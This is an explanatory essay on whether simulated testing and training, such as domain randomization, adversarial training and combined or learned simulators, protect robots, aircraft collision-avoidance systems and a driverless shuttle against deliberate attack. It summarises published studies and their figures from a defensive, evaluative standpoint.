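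They call the events consistent with a deliberate attack. The experiment supports the view that a ground transmitter could have caused the alerts, but it doesn't show intent, and the FAA's explanation also involves a ground transmitter. The constant altitude is the best evidence against stray interference, since random noise would be unlikely to produce it. Even if the cause was a careless test, false signals triggered resolution advisories on airliners in flight. The suspected method differs from the one in CISA's advisory because it imitates an older type of transponder, but it still undermines the reassurance that such alerts happen only in the laboratory.

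### What the encounter models left out

None of this contradicts the simulated comparison. For encounters between real aircraft that fly as the models describe, ACAS X reduced near collisions and needless alerts, and there were enough runs to establish both. But the simulation assumes that every transponder reply comes from an aircraft in the encounter. Lee and colleagues simplified their stress tests further by giving each system exact measurements of the other aircraft's position. Adding ordinary measurement errors would have made the tests more realistic, but every measurement would still have been of an aircraft that was there. A reply that came from no aircraft had probability zero, so neither 75 million random encounters nor a longer search could have produced one.

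The same assumption enters the design of ACAS X through T, the probabilities that describe how an encounter develops. If a false reply indicates an aircraft just above, descending may be the best-scoring action in the table, and it would be the right one if the aircraft existed. The main safety measure would also miss the problem, because an airliner can't collide with a false aircraft. A run in which a false aircraft forces an airliner to descend counts as a failure only if the airliner then comes too close to a real one.

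Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues did not test their laboratory attacks on ACAS X, so their results don't show that the attacks work on it, and CISA lists only TCAS II as affected. They note that the draft ACAS X standards, apparently by accident, remove the weakness that let them switch off resolution advisories, because the new logic doesn't use the setting they changed. For false aircraft, the evidence on ACAS X comes from an earlier study they cite, which simulated such attacks and found a theoretical success rate of 44% to 79%, with an average change in altitude of 590 feet. That result is a reason to test real ACAS X equipment, and shows that a simulator can include false aircraft once somebody thinks of adding them.

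The simulator's omissions are one problem, and changes in attackers' capabilities over time are another. Earlier researchers suspected that false aircraft were possible but could not reply fast enough to create one at close range. A threat model could reasonably have excluded the attack for that reason until radio equipment and software improved.

Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues suggest that each aircraft could check whether a signal arrives from the vertical angle implied by the altitude reported in the signal. This would make it hard to use a transmitter on the ground to imitate an aircraft overhead, which is where the Washington intruder appeared to be. But if the check wrongly rejected a real aircraft, it could cause a collision. The existing encounter models are well suited to measuring that risk because they can simulate millions of genuine aircraft, and researchers can count how many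 the check rejects.

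## Does training in randomized simulations protect against deliberate attack?

Engineers also use simulators to train a system before testing it. If the training is varied enough, the system may learn to cope with conditions that nobody simulated, and its maker might hope that these include the conditions an attacker would create. Most of the evidence comes from walking robots and robot hands, which researchers can disturb far more freely than a shuttle with passengers.

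### How domain randomization works

Engineers first build a simulator and calibrate it against the real machine. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) explains that this helps the randomized simulators cover the variation in the real world. The engineers then choose settings to vary, such as friction, part masses, motor delays, sensor noise and surface colours, and give each a range. At the start of every simulated run, the computer draws a value for each setting. The controller attempts its task, and a learning algorithm adjusts the controller to score higher. After a very large number of runs, the engineers copy the controller to the real machine, often with no further training.

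Let ξ be the settings drawn for one run, p(ξ) their distribution, θ the adjustable numbers inside the controller, and J(θ, ξ) the score that the controller can expect under those settings. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, give the objective of domain randomization as maximizing

J(θ) = the average of J(θ, ξ) over ξ drawn from p(ξ).

Training in randomized simulations has been traced to the Monte Carlo method of 1949, which computes results from repeated random sampling. In the 1990s, researchers added random noise to simulated sensors and motors during training and arguably achieved the first transfer from simulation to a real robot.

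*Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies* (Mozifian, Gamboa Higuera and colleagues, 2019) reports that a controller trained on too narrow a range of simulation settings fails to generalize, while too wide a range can make it perform poorly, partly because some settings make the task impossible.

### From coloured blocks to a Rubik's Cube

The best-known early success is a network that finds objects on a table. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained it on crude simulated images. For each image, they randomized the lights, the camera's position and angle, and the number of irrelevant objects, from 0 to 10. They also covered every surface in random flat colours, gradients or checks, so the images looked nothing like a real room. On 480 webcam photographs of eight kinds of object,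 the network's average error was about 1.5 centimetres, small enough for a robot arm to grasp objects among clutter. Its error on simulated images was 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres, so part of the reality gap remained. In most cases, versions of the network trained only on simulated images did as well as versions first trained on photographs.

Two years later, OpenAI trained a five-fingered robot hand in simulation to solve a real Rubik's Cube. An ordinary program worked out the moves, and the network had to carry them out without dropping the cube. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) replaced hand-picked ranges for the simulation's settings with automatic domain randomization. Training began in a single simulated environment that matched measurements of the real hand. Periodically, the algorithm fixed one setting at the edge of its range and measured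 how well the controller did there. It moved the edge outward if the average result was above an upper threshold and inward if it was below a lower one. Training continued as the ranges grew, and it eventually covered about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

The controller also had a memory, and Akkaya and colleagues found signs that it used the first moments of a run to infer how that particular hand and cube behaved. Besides randomizing the simulation, the researchers corrected the simulated finger joints, which also improved performance significantly. To cover physical effects they had not modelled, they disturbed the simulated hand with randomly generated neural networks. They considered this an adversarial method, but they did not train the networks to make the hand fail.

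### What the theory assumes

Several theoretical results bound how much worse a controller can do in the world than in simulation. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) defines the sim-to-real gap of a controller π as

Gap(π) = V* − V(π),

where V(π) is the score that π can expect in the real world and V* is what the best possible controller would score there. The analysis assumes that the real world is one of the simulators in the randomized set. Muratore and colleagues describe a different bound, which estimates how far a controller's results on its training simulators overstate its results on new ones. It assumes that the new ones come from the same distribution, so it has the same weakness against an attacker as the bound on P(F).

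Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, show that changing a simulator's masses, friction and motor settings has the same effect as adding extra twisting force (torque) at each joint. The simulator's equations limit which extra torques are possible, and a real robot is "in the set" only if its difference from the simulated one matches one of them. Some real effects, such as certain kinds of gear friction, don't. Cha and colleagues therefore add torques from a small neural network with new random weights in every run, which widens the set but keeps the disturbances random. They report that this made a 100-kilogram humanoid robot more robust than existing methods did.

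A more general bound comes from the theory of prediction. He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, a review of 232 works, use it to organize the field. For yes-or-no predictions, such as whether an image contains a pedestrian,

error in the world ≤ error in simulation + ½ d + λ,

where d measures how differently the two sets of inputs can make a pair of predictors disagree, and λ is the lowest combined error that any single predictor could achieve on both. Suppose a pedestrian detector is wrong on 1% of simulated images, and an attacker controls the real images so well that the detector is always wrong. The left side is then 1, so ½ d + λ must be at least 0.99. The bound is still true, but it gives the maker no protection, because the attacker has chosen the inputs that determine d. He and Xu warn that even without an attacker it is "not a control guarantee" for robots, since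 each error changes what the robot sees next and errors can build up.

### The average and the worst case

Even if the simulator can produce every disturbance an attacker might use, random training may never produce the harmful one. Suppose a robot receives 20 pushes during a walk, each from one of 8 directions. There are 8²⁰, or about 10¹⁸, possible sequences. If exactly one of them topples the robot, a billion random training runs have about a one-in-a-billion chance of including it.

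If a trillion sequences topple the robot, a billion runs will include nearly 900 of them. But they account for less than one run in a million, so learning to survive them barely raises the average score. Suppose one controller scores 10 in every run except one in a million, when it falls and scores 0. A slower, more careful controller scores 9 every time. Domain randomization favors the first because it averages 9.99999, but anyone worried about an attacker should prefer the second because its worst score is 9 instead of 0.

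If the attacker can tell after each push which direction leaves the robot least stable, it may need only 160 comparisons, 8 for each of the 20 pushes, instead of trying all 10¹⁸ sequences.

Training on random sensor faults can also leave a detector unprepared for deliberate attack. Suppose engineers train the shuttle's pedestrian detector on lidar data with 10% of the points deleted at random. If a pedestrian normally returns 50 points, the chance that all 50 are missing from a training example is 10⁻⁵⁰. The laser attacks on real lidars removed nearly all the points in the targeted area at once, so this training would hardly prepare the detector for them.

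Robust adversarial reinforcement learning changes the objective. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, train two programs together: a controller μ and an adversary ν, which pushes the simulated robot at chosen points on its body. If R(μ, ν) is the controller's expected score, the goal is

the maximum over μ of the minimum over ν of R(μ, ν).

Training alternates between improving the controller against a fixed adversary and training the adversary to better disturb a fixed controller. Pinto and colleagues warn that a controller trained against an adversary that never changes could simply learn that adversary's patterns. They tested the method on five simulated tasks, training 50 controllers for each. On the four harder tasks, the method gave a higher average score than ordinary training even when nothing disturbed the robot.

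Training gives a weaker guarantee than the formula. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) notes that the exact solution can be prohibitively hard to find for the neural networks that control robots, and *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) still starts from the same max–min problem. In practice, the trained adversary is one particular ν. A controller scores at least as well against it as against the worst possible ν, so surviving a trained adversary doesn't prove that the controller would survive every adversary with the same powers.

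### Toppling a four-legged robot

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, compared random and deliberately chosen disturbances on ANYmal, a four-legged robot. They first tested a simple controller that walks blind at 0.4 metres per second on flat ground in simulation. In four standard tests, they pushed the robot with up to 100 newtons along each axis, in constant, changing or sudden patterns. The robot never fell in 1,000 trials, which by the rule of three puts its chance of falling in such tests below about 0.3%. An adversary trained by reinforcement learning, with the same maximum force, made it fall every time.

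That controller had not practised with random pushes, so the researchers trained another using domain randomization, again with pushes of up to 100 newtons. It withstood larger forces than a controller trained without random pushes, but a learned adversary limited to the same 100 newtons still made the robot fall.

The researchers also invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to topple a simulated robot run by the simple controller. The volunteers used joysticks to push the robot and interfere with its steering. Each had five minutes, and three succeeded. The robot stayed up for an average of 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds in their attacks. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers trained an adversary that could not see the robot's joints and could act only five times a second. It needed 1.38 seconds to topple the robot. The comparison is still rough, since the adversary had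 practised beforehand, but it suggests that having a few people push a robot for an afternoon is a weak test.

Shi and colleagues then attacked a much stronger controller, which had rarely failed in the field. A winning team had used it in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a US military research agency's competition for robots in caves and tunnels. The adversary could alter the speed commands by up to 0.5 metres per second, falsify the robot's estimate of its own tilt by up to 3 degrees, and push each foot with up to 15 newtons, roughly the weight of 1.5 kilograms. It could change each disturbance only gradually. Within these limits, no single kind of disturbance toppled the simulated robot, but any two kinds together did.

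The researchers repeated the attack on a real ANYmal walking on flat ground. They used only false tilt readings and altered commands, because they could not reproduce the simulated forces accurately. With tilt errors of up to 3 degrees, the robot lost its balance, and an automatic stop cut in before it hit the ground. It stayed up with errors of up to 2 degrees. Both results matched the simulation. In a separate measurement during an ordinary indoor walk, the robot's tilt estimate was at times wrong by almost 3 degrees. The errors in the attack were therefore no larger than normal ones, but they came at the worst moments.

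In this test of the controller, the adversary read the robot's own sensor data and altered its inputs up to 50 times a second. A real attacker could do that only after getting into the robot's software, so the test does not demonstrate that a stranger could topple the robot. Still, it shows that a weakness found in simulation can be real, and that years of good performance in rough terrain had not revealed this one.

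### Attack, retrain, attack again

Engineers can use a successful attack to retrain the controller. For the competition controller, Shi and colleagues replaced the random disturbances with the learned adversary in 5% of cases. They then trained new adversaries against the retrained controller and allowed them tilt errors of up to 5 degrees. None succeeded, in simulation or on the real robot, even when the operator also disturbed the robot. The retrained controller also kept its balance on a wet whiteboard, where the original had quickly lost it, and followed speed commands about as accurately as the original.

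Another experiment shows how such a repair can go wrong. The researchers let the first adversary push a robot running the simple blind controller from only one side. After this adversary toppled the robot, they retrained the controller against it. They then trained a second adversary that could push from both sides. It also toppled the robot, mostly with pushes from the side the first adversary could not use.

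In another version of the experiment, the gap was in the randomization, because the controller had practised only with random pushes within 45 degrees of straight ahead or straight behind. The first adversary exposed a weakness against pushes to one side, and retraining fixed that side but left the other weak. A second adversary exposed the remaining weakness, and after more retraining the controller resisted pushes to both sides much better.

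Both experiments took place in simulation, and the researchers created the gaps on purpose, so the results don't show how often a repair leaves another weakness in practice. Go-playing programs offer a less artificial example of repeated attack and repair. In the second experiment, two rounds were enough to cover both sides, which is encouraging, but this worked because the adversary's list included sideways pushes from either direction. Without them, the controller would have ended every round able to resist all the attacks its makers could think of, but a push from the side would still have knocked it over.

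The choice of the adversary's goal can also hide a weakness in the controller. Pinto and colleagues reward the adversary for lowering the controller's score. When Shi and colleagues tried this, the adversary never toppled the robot. A fall scored 0, while clumsy walking drew penalties, so the adversary lowered the score more by making the robot walk badly. It toppled the robot only when the researchers rewarded it for causing falls.

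### Random and chosen disturbances on a humanoid

The clearest comparison of the two kinds of training is a study of the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. In *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) let the random disturbances and the learned adversary alter the same things, including sensor readings, joint commands and motor strength, within the same limits. The adversary also chose when to act and was penalized for every step on which it did. It learned to leave the robot alone on flat ground and attack when the robot was about to climb stairs. The table shows how often controllers succeeded at their task in simulation.

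| Disturbance in the test | Trained without disturbances | Trained with random disturbances | Trained against the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 77.3% | 94.4% | 97.4% |
| Chosen by a learned adversary | 0% | 0% | 95.7% |

Training in randomized simulations raised the success rate under random disturbances by 17 percentage points but made no measurable difference under attack. A maker who tested only with random disturbances would have seen success rates of 94.4% and 97.4% and concluded that the two methods were nearly equivalent.

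The adversarially trained controller also did better on a real robot in ordinary conditions. Over 20 attempts on each of five surfaces, it completed 90 of 100 crossings, compared with 64 for the controller trained with random disturbances. The largest difference was on stairs, with 17 successes to 9. The adversarially trained controller also completed a 48-second dance, while the other had to stop after 26 seconds. Nobody attacked the real robot, so these results concern natural disturbances only.

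Adversarial training can make a controller too cautious. Zhang and colleagues also trained controllers against an adversary that disturbed the robot at every step. As they made this adversary stronger, the resulting controllers became worse at moving without disturbances than the controller trained with random disturbances. This ability declined less in controllers trained against the more selective adversary. He and Xu argue more generally that the caution produced by worst-case training helps when failure would be serious and conditions are unknown, but otherwise reduces performance needlessly.

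He and Xu's review also gives reason to treat the exact percentages with care. They graded one main claim from each of 185 papers on robot learning. In 145 of these, the experiment isolated the factor credited with the result, but only 15 of those also reported how much the results varied. They found no independent replication of any claim. Their selection was not random and excluded autonomous driving, so the shares may not hold for the whole field, and the shuttle's maker could rely on them even less.

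### The limits on the adversary

An adversary used in training must have limits. Muratore and colleagues point out that without them it can always create a situation in which the controller cannot win, so the controller learns nothing. Shi and colleagues based their limits on experience with robots in the field. For instance, they ruled out a force of 10,000 newtons on a 50-kilogram robot because they would learn nothing from it about normal operation.

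These limits are sensible for natural disturbances, which rarely exceed what engineers have seen before, but a vandal can kick the robot's foot with far more than 15 newtons of force. The competition controller also relies on 208 measurements of ground height around the robot, and Shi and colleagues did not let their adversary falsify any of them. They expect these measurements to be vulnerable too, but say their method may not be the best way to attack so many inputs at once. They also say it cannot guarantee finding every weakness, even among the disturbances it covers.

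The shuttle's maker could train it against an adversary that controls other cars, deletes blocks of lidar points and adds errors to the estimated position. This would probably make the shuttle much harder to defeat with those methods than randomized training would, and it might also help in bad weather. But the maker would have no reason to expect protection against a handwritten sign, because the adversary in training would never have used one.

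## How far do simulated results carry over to real machines?

Shi and colleagues attacked a walking robot in simulation, then repeated the attack on a real one, and the results matched. Simulated tests of driving systems have often produced results that carried over less well.

A system given the same test in a simulator and on a real machine can pass both, fail both, or pass only one. A test-aware adversary benefits when the system passes in simulation but fails in reality. Few studies count such cases. Lambertenghi and colleagues surveyed 235 studies of the reality gap and found that 107 compared sensor data or perception, 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions, and only 8 reported how often the system passed or failed, or how often a human had to take over.

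### One test in two simulators

An early study, *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, 2020), compared two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. The researchers used both to test PeVi, a camera-based system that warns drivers about pedestrians. They kept the scene simple, with a straight road, one car and one pedestrian crossing from the right. An automated search varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's starting position, direction and speed. They counted a violation when the car hit or nearly hit the pedestrian and PeVi had not detected them.

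The search produced 400 scenarios in each simulator, with 229 violations in PreScan and 236 in Pro-SiVIC. Although the totals were similar, many violations did not recur when the researchers ran each simulator's scenarios in the other. Only 78 of the PreScan violations (34%) recurred in Pro-SiVIC, while 212 of the Pro-SiVIC violations (90%) recurred in PreScan.

Of the 151 PreScan violations that disappeared, 106 disappeared because the car and the pedestrian no longer came close to each other, and 45 because PeVi now detected the pedestrian. So most of this disagreement came from how the simulators moved the car and the pedestrian. The study used no real car, so it can't show which simulator was right. The only consistent pattern was that every scenario with the car at 72 kilometres an hour or more ended in a violation.

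### Simulated and physical cars

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) compared a simulator with a one-sixteenth-scale physical car. Three neural networks steered the car around a track using camera images, which the researchers distorted with 19 effects, such as blur and fog, at five strengths. The car left the road in 197 of 285 simulated runs and 206 of 285 physical runs. These totals were similar, but the difference was larger when the researchers changed brightness, contrast or saturation, with failures in 27 of 45 simulated runs and 38 of 45 physical runs.

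Stocco and colleagues also attacked the networks by adding a calculated pattern to the camera images. The car failed in 32 of 36 simulated runs and 22 of 36 physical runs. One network failed every time in both settings, while another failed in 8 of 12 simulated runs and none of the 12 physical ones. The researchers suggest that noise in real images makes this attack less effective.

The comparison is not exact, so this is only tentatively good news. The researchers trained one copy of each network on simulated images and another on real images, so the difference may partly reflect the training. They also added the pattern in software, which avoids the problems of printing it and filming it under changing light.

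In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) later used a similar small car to look for the source of the differences. They tested two driving systems. The end-to-end system uses a single neural network to turn camera images into driving commands. The modular system detects obstacles with lidar and then plans a path around them. They ran both on a real track, in simulation and in mixed reality, where a real car drives on the track while software inserts virtual objects into its sensor data. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or with the car off the road.

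| System and course | Runs per setting | Real failures | Simulated failures | Mixed-reality failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy obstacles | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| End-to-end, hard obstacles | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Modular, easy obstacles | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Modular, hard obstacles | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Modular, unfamiliar room | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
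| Total | 29 | 7 | 5 | 7 |

The simulation reproduced none of the seven real failures and produced five that did not happen in reality. Its verdict was therefore wrong in 12 of 29 runs (41%), even though the failure rates were fairly close, at 17% in simulation and 24% on the real track. Mixed reality gave the right number of failures in every row. The sample is small and the tests used toy-sized cars indoors, so the percentages may not apply to a full-sized shuttle.

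To find the cause of the modular system's failures, the researchers gave its planner the exact positions of the obstacles. The system then completed all eight real and all eight simulated runs, so the failures came from perception. In separate tests, the simulated car travelled 30% farther than the real one when given the same commands, and turned left with a radius 45% smaller. With perfect perception, these errors did not change any results on this course. A large simulator error can therefore hardly matter for a given test, even when a less obvious error decides the result.

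### Tests that change their verdict

These comparisons are harder to interpret if simulated tests are flaky, meaning that the same test can pass on one run and fail on another. In *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), the researchers discarded flaky tests, which made up 1% to 5% of their simulated driving tests, depending on the definition of failure. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) reports that Osikowicz and colleagues more recently found a third of their driving scenarios in the CARLA simulator to be potentially flaky. Causes included bugs and the software that draws the images.

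Fixing the random seed should make runs repeatable, but *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) explains that results can still vary when several programs run at once. The system under test can also be random. One of the paper's examples is a robot controller that may choose different actions given the same instruction and starting position.

A statistical bound can still hold when tests are flaky. If the maker draws scenarios independently and the random variation is independent between runs, the rule of three limits the average failure probability in simulation. Flakiness causes more trouble for searches, which use earlier runs to choose later ones and may follow a near miss that never recurs. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes work by Amini and colleagues, who trained classifiers to predict from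 a few runs whether a test is flaky.

Discarding flaky tests may remove scenarios that matter to an attacker. Suppose the shuttle fails a scenario in 10% of runs. A single test will probably miss the problem, but someone who can set up the scenario 20 times has an 88% chance of causing at least one failure, assuming the attempts are independent and the shuttle behaves as it does in simulation. Repeating a flaky test and recording its failure rate is safer than discarding it.

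### Combining simulators

Engineers can also compare results from several simulators. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) combined two general-purpose simulators to test a lane-keeping system, giving priority to failures that appeared in both. This predicted failures on a digital twin, a virtual copy of a particular physical car, better than either simulator did alone, though the twin was itself a simulation. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* also prioritizes failures on which simulators agree, but does so during the search to avoid wasting time on failures specific to one simulator.

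Keeping only the failures that both simulators show is a sensible way to filter out false alarms, but it can also discard real failures. It would have removed 151 of the 229 violations that Borg and colleagues found in PreScan. A manufacturer worried about attacks should investigate at least some of the discarded violations on a real car. A pass in both simulators is also weak evidence of safety if both leave out the same threat. For example, if neither can represent a laser aimed at the shuttle's lidar, the shuttle will pass the test in both.

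In November 2026, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues combined a fast, simple simulator with a slow, detailed one in *SimFusion*. They first ran the same scenarios in both simulators and trained a classifier to predict when the two verdicts would agree. During a search for failures, SimFusion uses the fast simulator when the predicted probability of agreement is above 0.8, and the detailed one otherwise. The table shows the average number of failures per search that the detailed simulator confirmed, with the same time limit for each method.

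| Situation | Fast simulator only | Detailed simulator only | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | 17 | 76 | 247 |
| Another car cutting in | 0 | 129 | 177 |
| Highway lane change | 6 | 16 | 44 |

Overall, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as the detailed simulator alone and used 31% fewer detailed runs. In a separate comparison, it found only 17% to 22% more failures than a version that chose between the simulators at random instead of using the classifier. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from mixing fast and detailed runs, and only part of it from the classifier.

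The experiment also shows why a high agreement rate can mislead. The fast and detailed simulators agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for the other, but most of these were passes. Both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of all scenarios. The researchers also sampled scenarios that had passed in the fast simulator and that SimFusion had not run in the detailed one. When they ran this sample in the detailed simulator, 20% of the pedestrian cases and 16% of the highway cases failed.

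SimFusion is a good way to find more failures, but the passes it reports need checking. Its results are also judged against the detailed simulator, so they don't show how many failures would occur on a real car.

### Learned simulators

Conventional simulators calculate sensor data from the shapes of objects and the behaviour of light. A learned simulator is a generative model trained on recordings to produce sensor data. Stocco and colleagues used an early form of this idea in 2021, when they trained a model to make simulated track images look real. They used the converted images to train a program that estimated the physical car's position on the track with an average error of 2.3 centimetres.

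The Waymo World Model, announced in February 2026, generates whole driving scenes. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a large and varied collection of videos. Waymo trained Genie 3 further to produce lidar data as well as camera images, in the form its own sensors would record. Engineers can change the vehicle's actions, rearrange roads and other road users, or describe a scene in words. They can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into simulated camera and lidar data.

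Simulation adds events that a fleet rarely or never records. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded street, an elephant and a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume. Simulation can also explore what would have happened if a vehicle had driven on instead of giving way. Testbeds that rebuild recorded streets, such as Li and colleagues' AETHER, start from a particular drive in a particular place. Waymo says that purely reconstructive methods break down visually if the simulated route moves too far from the recorded one, but that its own model stays realistic.

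That statement, like Waymo's description of the scenes as "hyper-realistic", is a company claim. The announcement does not compare generated sensor data with measurements from matching real drives. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn in their survey that a learned simulator that matches a recording may not remain accurate after the vehicle leaves the recorded path. They add that real and synthetic images can look alike to people but produce different responses inside a neural network.

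Robotics researchers have similar hopes for models that generate video in response to a robot's actions. These models can create a new scene from text or a picture, which saves much of the work of building a physical simulation. But Badithela, Snyder and colleagues caution in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) that the generated video can still contain things that aren't real, and that the models have difficulty reproducing real motion accurately.

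### Attacks missing from the training data

A learned simulator can plausibly show some attacks that were not in its training data, because it can combine familiar things in new ways. An engineer could ask for a man surrounding the shuttle with traffic cones, or for a board reading "hospital stop closed, turn back". This is an advantage over a fixed catalogue of signs, although the engineer would still have to think of the attack, and the model would have to draw the letters clearly enough for the shuttle to read them.

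The laser is a harder case because its effect depends on the lidar's receiver. Ordinary videos contain no information about how that receiver responds to false pulses, and lidar recordings made without an attack contain very little. If an engineer described the attack, a model might still produce a scene with missing points, but their number and position would be guesses.

A model's prediction about an attack missing from its training data could be badly wrong. Pulse fingerprinting blocked most of an early laser attack but not the version that Sato and colleagues adapted to get around it. Recordings of the early attack alone would have provided no basis for predicting that difference.

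A direct test would be fairly simple to design. Engineers could record a new attack on a physical lidar, keep the recordings out of the training data, and have the learned simulator generate the same situation. They could then check whether the shuttle's software misses the pedestrian at the same distances in the recorded and generated data. Waymo's announcement describes no such test, and none of its examples is a deliberate attack on a sensor. Until a maker has run this comparison for a given attack, the simulator's version of it is more useful for finding possible failures than for showing that the shuttle is safe.

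### Correcting a simulator with real trials

If the maker can run some real trials, it can use them to measure the simulator's average error and correct for it. Badithela and colleagues' method, SureSim, does this for robots using prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique that combines many easily obtained predictions with a few accurate measurements.

The method starts by drawing n + N situations from one distribution and simulating them all. The engineers choose n of them at random and repeat those on the real robot. If fᵢ is the simulated score in situation i and Yᵢ is the real score, the estimate of average real performance is

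(1/n) × the sum of (Yᵢ − fᵢ) over the n paired trials + (1/(n + N)) × the sum of fᵢ over all n + N simulations.

The expression before the plus sign is the average correction, and the rest is the average simulated score. Suppose the shuttle passes 96% of 1,060 simulated scenarios, and the maker repeats 60 of them on a test track. The shuttle passes 57 of those 60 in simulation and 54 on the track. The correction is (54 − 57)/60, or −5 percentage points, so the estimated real pass rate is 91%.

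Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm that had learned to pick up a tomato and place it on a plate. They scored its attempts with other objects from 0 to 1. With 60 real objects and no simulation, the 90% confidence interval for the average score was 0.187 wide. Adding 700 simulated objects narrowed it to 0.16. The researchers estimate that the simulations reduced the number of real trials needed for that precision by over 25%.

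The benefit of simulation depends on how well simulated scores predict real ones. In this experiment, the correlation was 0.72. In another, it was about −0.05, and the simulations didn't help. The number of real trials also limits this benefit. With 60 pairs, even 50,000 simulations could not reduce the uncertainty about the correction itself.

The guarantee requires that the real and simulated situations come from the same distribution. The experiment met this condition only approximately, because the extra simulated objects came from online collections, not from the researchers' set of about 120 real objects. Sim2Val, described in a survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues, also uses paired measurements, through a technique called control variates. Badithela and colleagues found that confidence intervals from this technique could contain the true average less often than stated.

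### The average gap and the worst gap

Perfectly correcting the simulator's average failure rate does not correct its verdicts on individual runs. In the experiment with 29 runs per setting, adding 7 percentage points to the simulated failure rate would give the right total, but 12 of the 29 verdicts would still be wrong. The simulator's false alarms and missed failures largely cancel out in the average, but an attacker can exploit the missed failures alone.

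Standard measures of the gap are averages as well. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, define the performance gap of a controller π as

G(π) = |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|,

where J is its average total score in each setting. They define the gaps in motion and sensing as averages over situations in the real world. These definitions suit their purpose, which is to help robots trained in simulation work in ordinary use.

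Suppose the shuttle's route has 1,000 equally likely conditions, and the gap in each is 1 if the simulator wrongly predicts whether the shuttle will pass and 0 if it predicts correctly. An average gap of 1% then means the simulator is wrong in ten conditions. In the worst case, the shuttle passes in simulation but fails on the road in all ten. One of these conditions arises by chance on one trip in a hundred, but an adversary can choose one of them for every trip.

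More generally, if every gap lies between 0 and 1 and the average is ε, the share of conditions with a gap of at least t is no more than ε/t. With an average gap of 0.01, at most 2% of conditions can have a gap of 0.5 or more. This limits the share of conditions with large gaps, but not how large those gaps are.

Random paired trials are a poor way to find the ten conditions. If the maker tests 60 of the 1,000 on the real shuttle, it has about a 54% chance of missing all ten. It would need about 260 trials for a 95% chance of finding at least one, and 995 for a 95% chance of finding all ten. However, 60 trials may be quite useful for estimating the average.

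Conformal prediction has the same limitation. This technique uses paired trials to produce a range that should contain the real result in, say, 90% of cases. Lambertenghi and colleagues note in their survey that the standard guarantee applies across test cases, not to each scenario, and requires new cases to be statistically interchangeable with earlier ones. An adversary breaks that condition by choosing cases from the remaining 10%.

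The maker can improve its chances by deliberately choosing some real trials from scenarios where two simulators give different results, where a small change reverses the outcome, or where the driving network's output is uncertain. Stocco and colleagues found that measuring this uncertainty in simulation could halve the number of physical tests, though selecting tests this way can miss some failures. Badithela and colleagues also suggest concentrating real trials where the gap between simulated and real results is likely to be large.

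The maker should keep trials meant to prove the simulator wrong separate from the random ones, because including them in a plain average would distort the estimate. With 100 days on a test track, for example, it could use 60 for random trials and 40 for these targeted ones. The targeted trials could include tests with a real laser and a real handwritten board, which a search over the simulator's settings might never suggest.

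## Would a perfect simulator be enough?

The laser and the false aircraft could defeat systems that had passed simulated tests because the simulators did not include them. The board game Go, however, can be simulated perfectly. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, capture groups of stones by surrounding them, and compete for territory. A computer can apply these rules exactly, so the simulated game is the real game. If an attacker beats a well-tested Go program, either the search for failures missed something it could have found or the attacker changed after the test. No search can try all of the roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions.

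### Winning without standing up

An adversarial policy is a controller trained to beat one particular opponent, called the victim. It can only act in the world they share, and cannot alter the victim's software or sensor data. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues trained such controllers for contests between simulated humanoid robots. The victims had practised against earlier versions of their opponents for at least 680 million time steps.

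The method depends on the victim staying the same. Let T(s, a, v) give the probabilities of what happens next if the adversary takes action a and the victim takes action v in situation s. If the victim always draws v from a fixed rule π, then

T′(s, a) = the average of T(s, a, v) over v drawn from π(s),

which no longer contains a choice by the victim. The contest has become a problem for one player, and ordinary reinforcement learning can search for a way to win it. Gleave and colleagues consider this realistic because makers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining can't introduce new faults.

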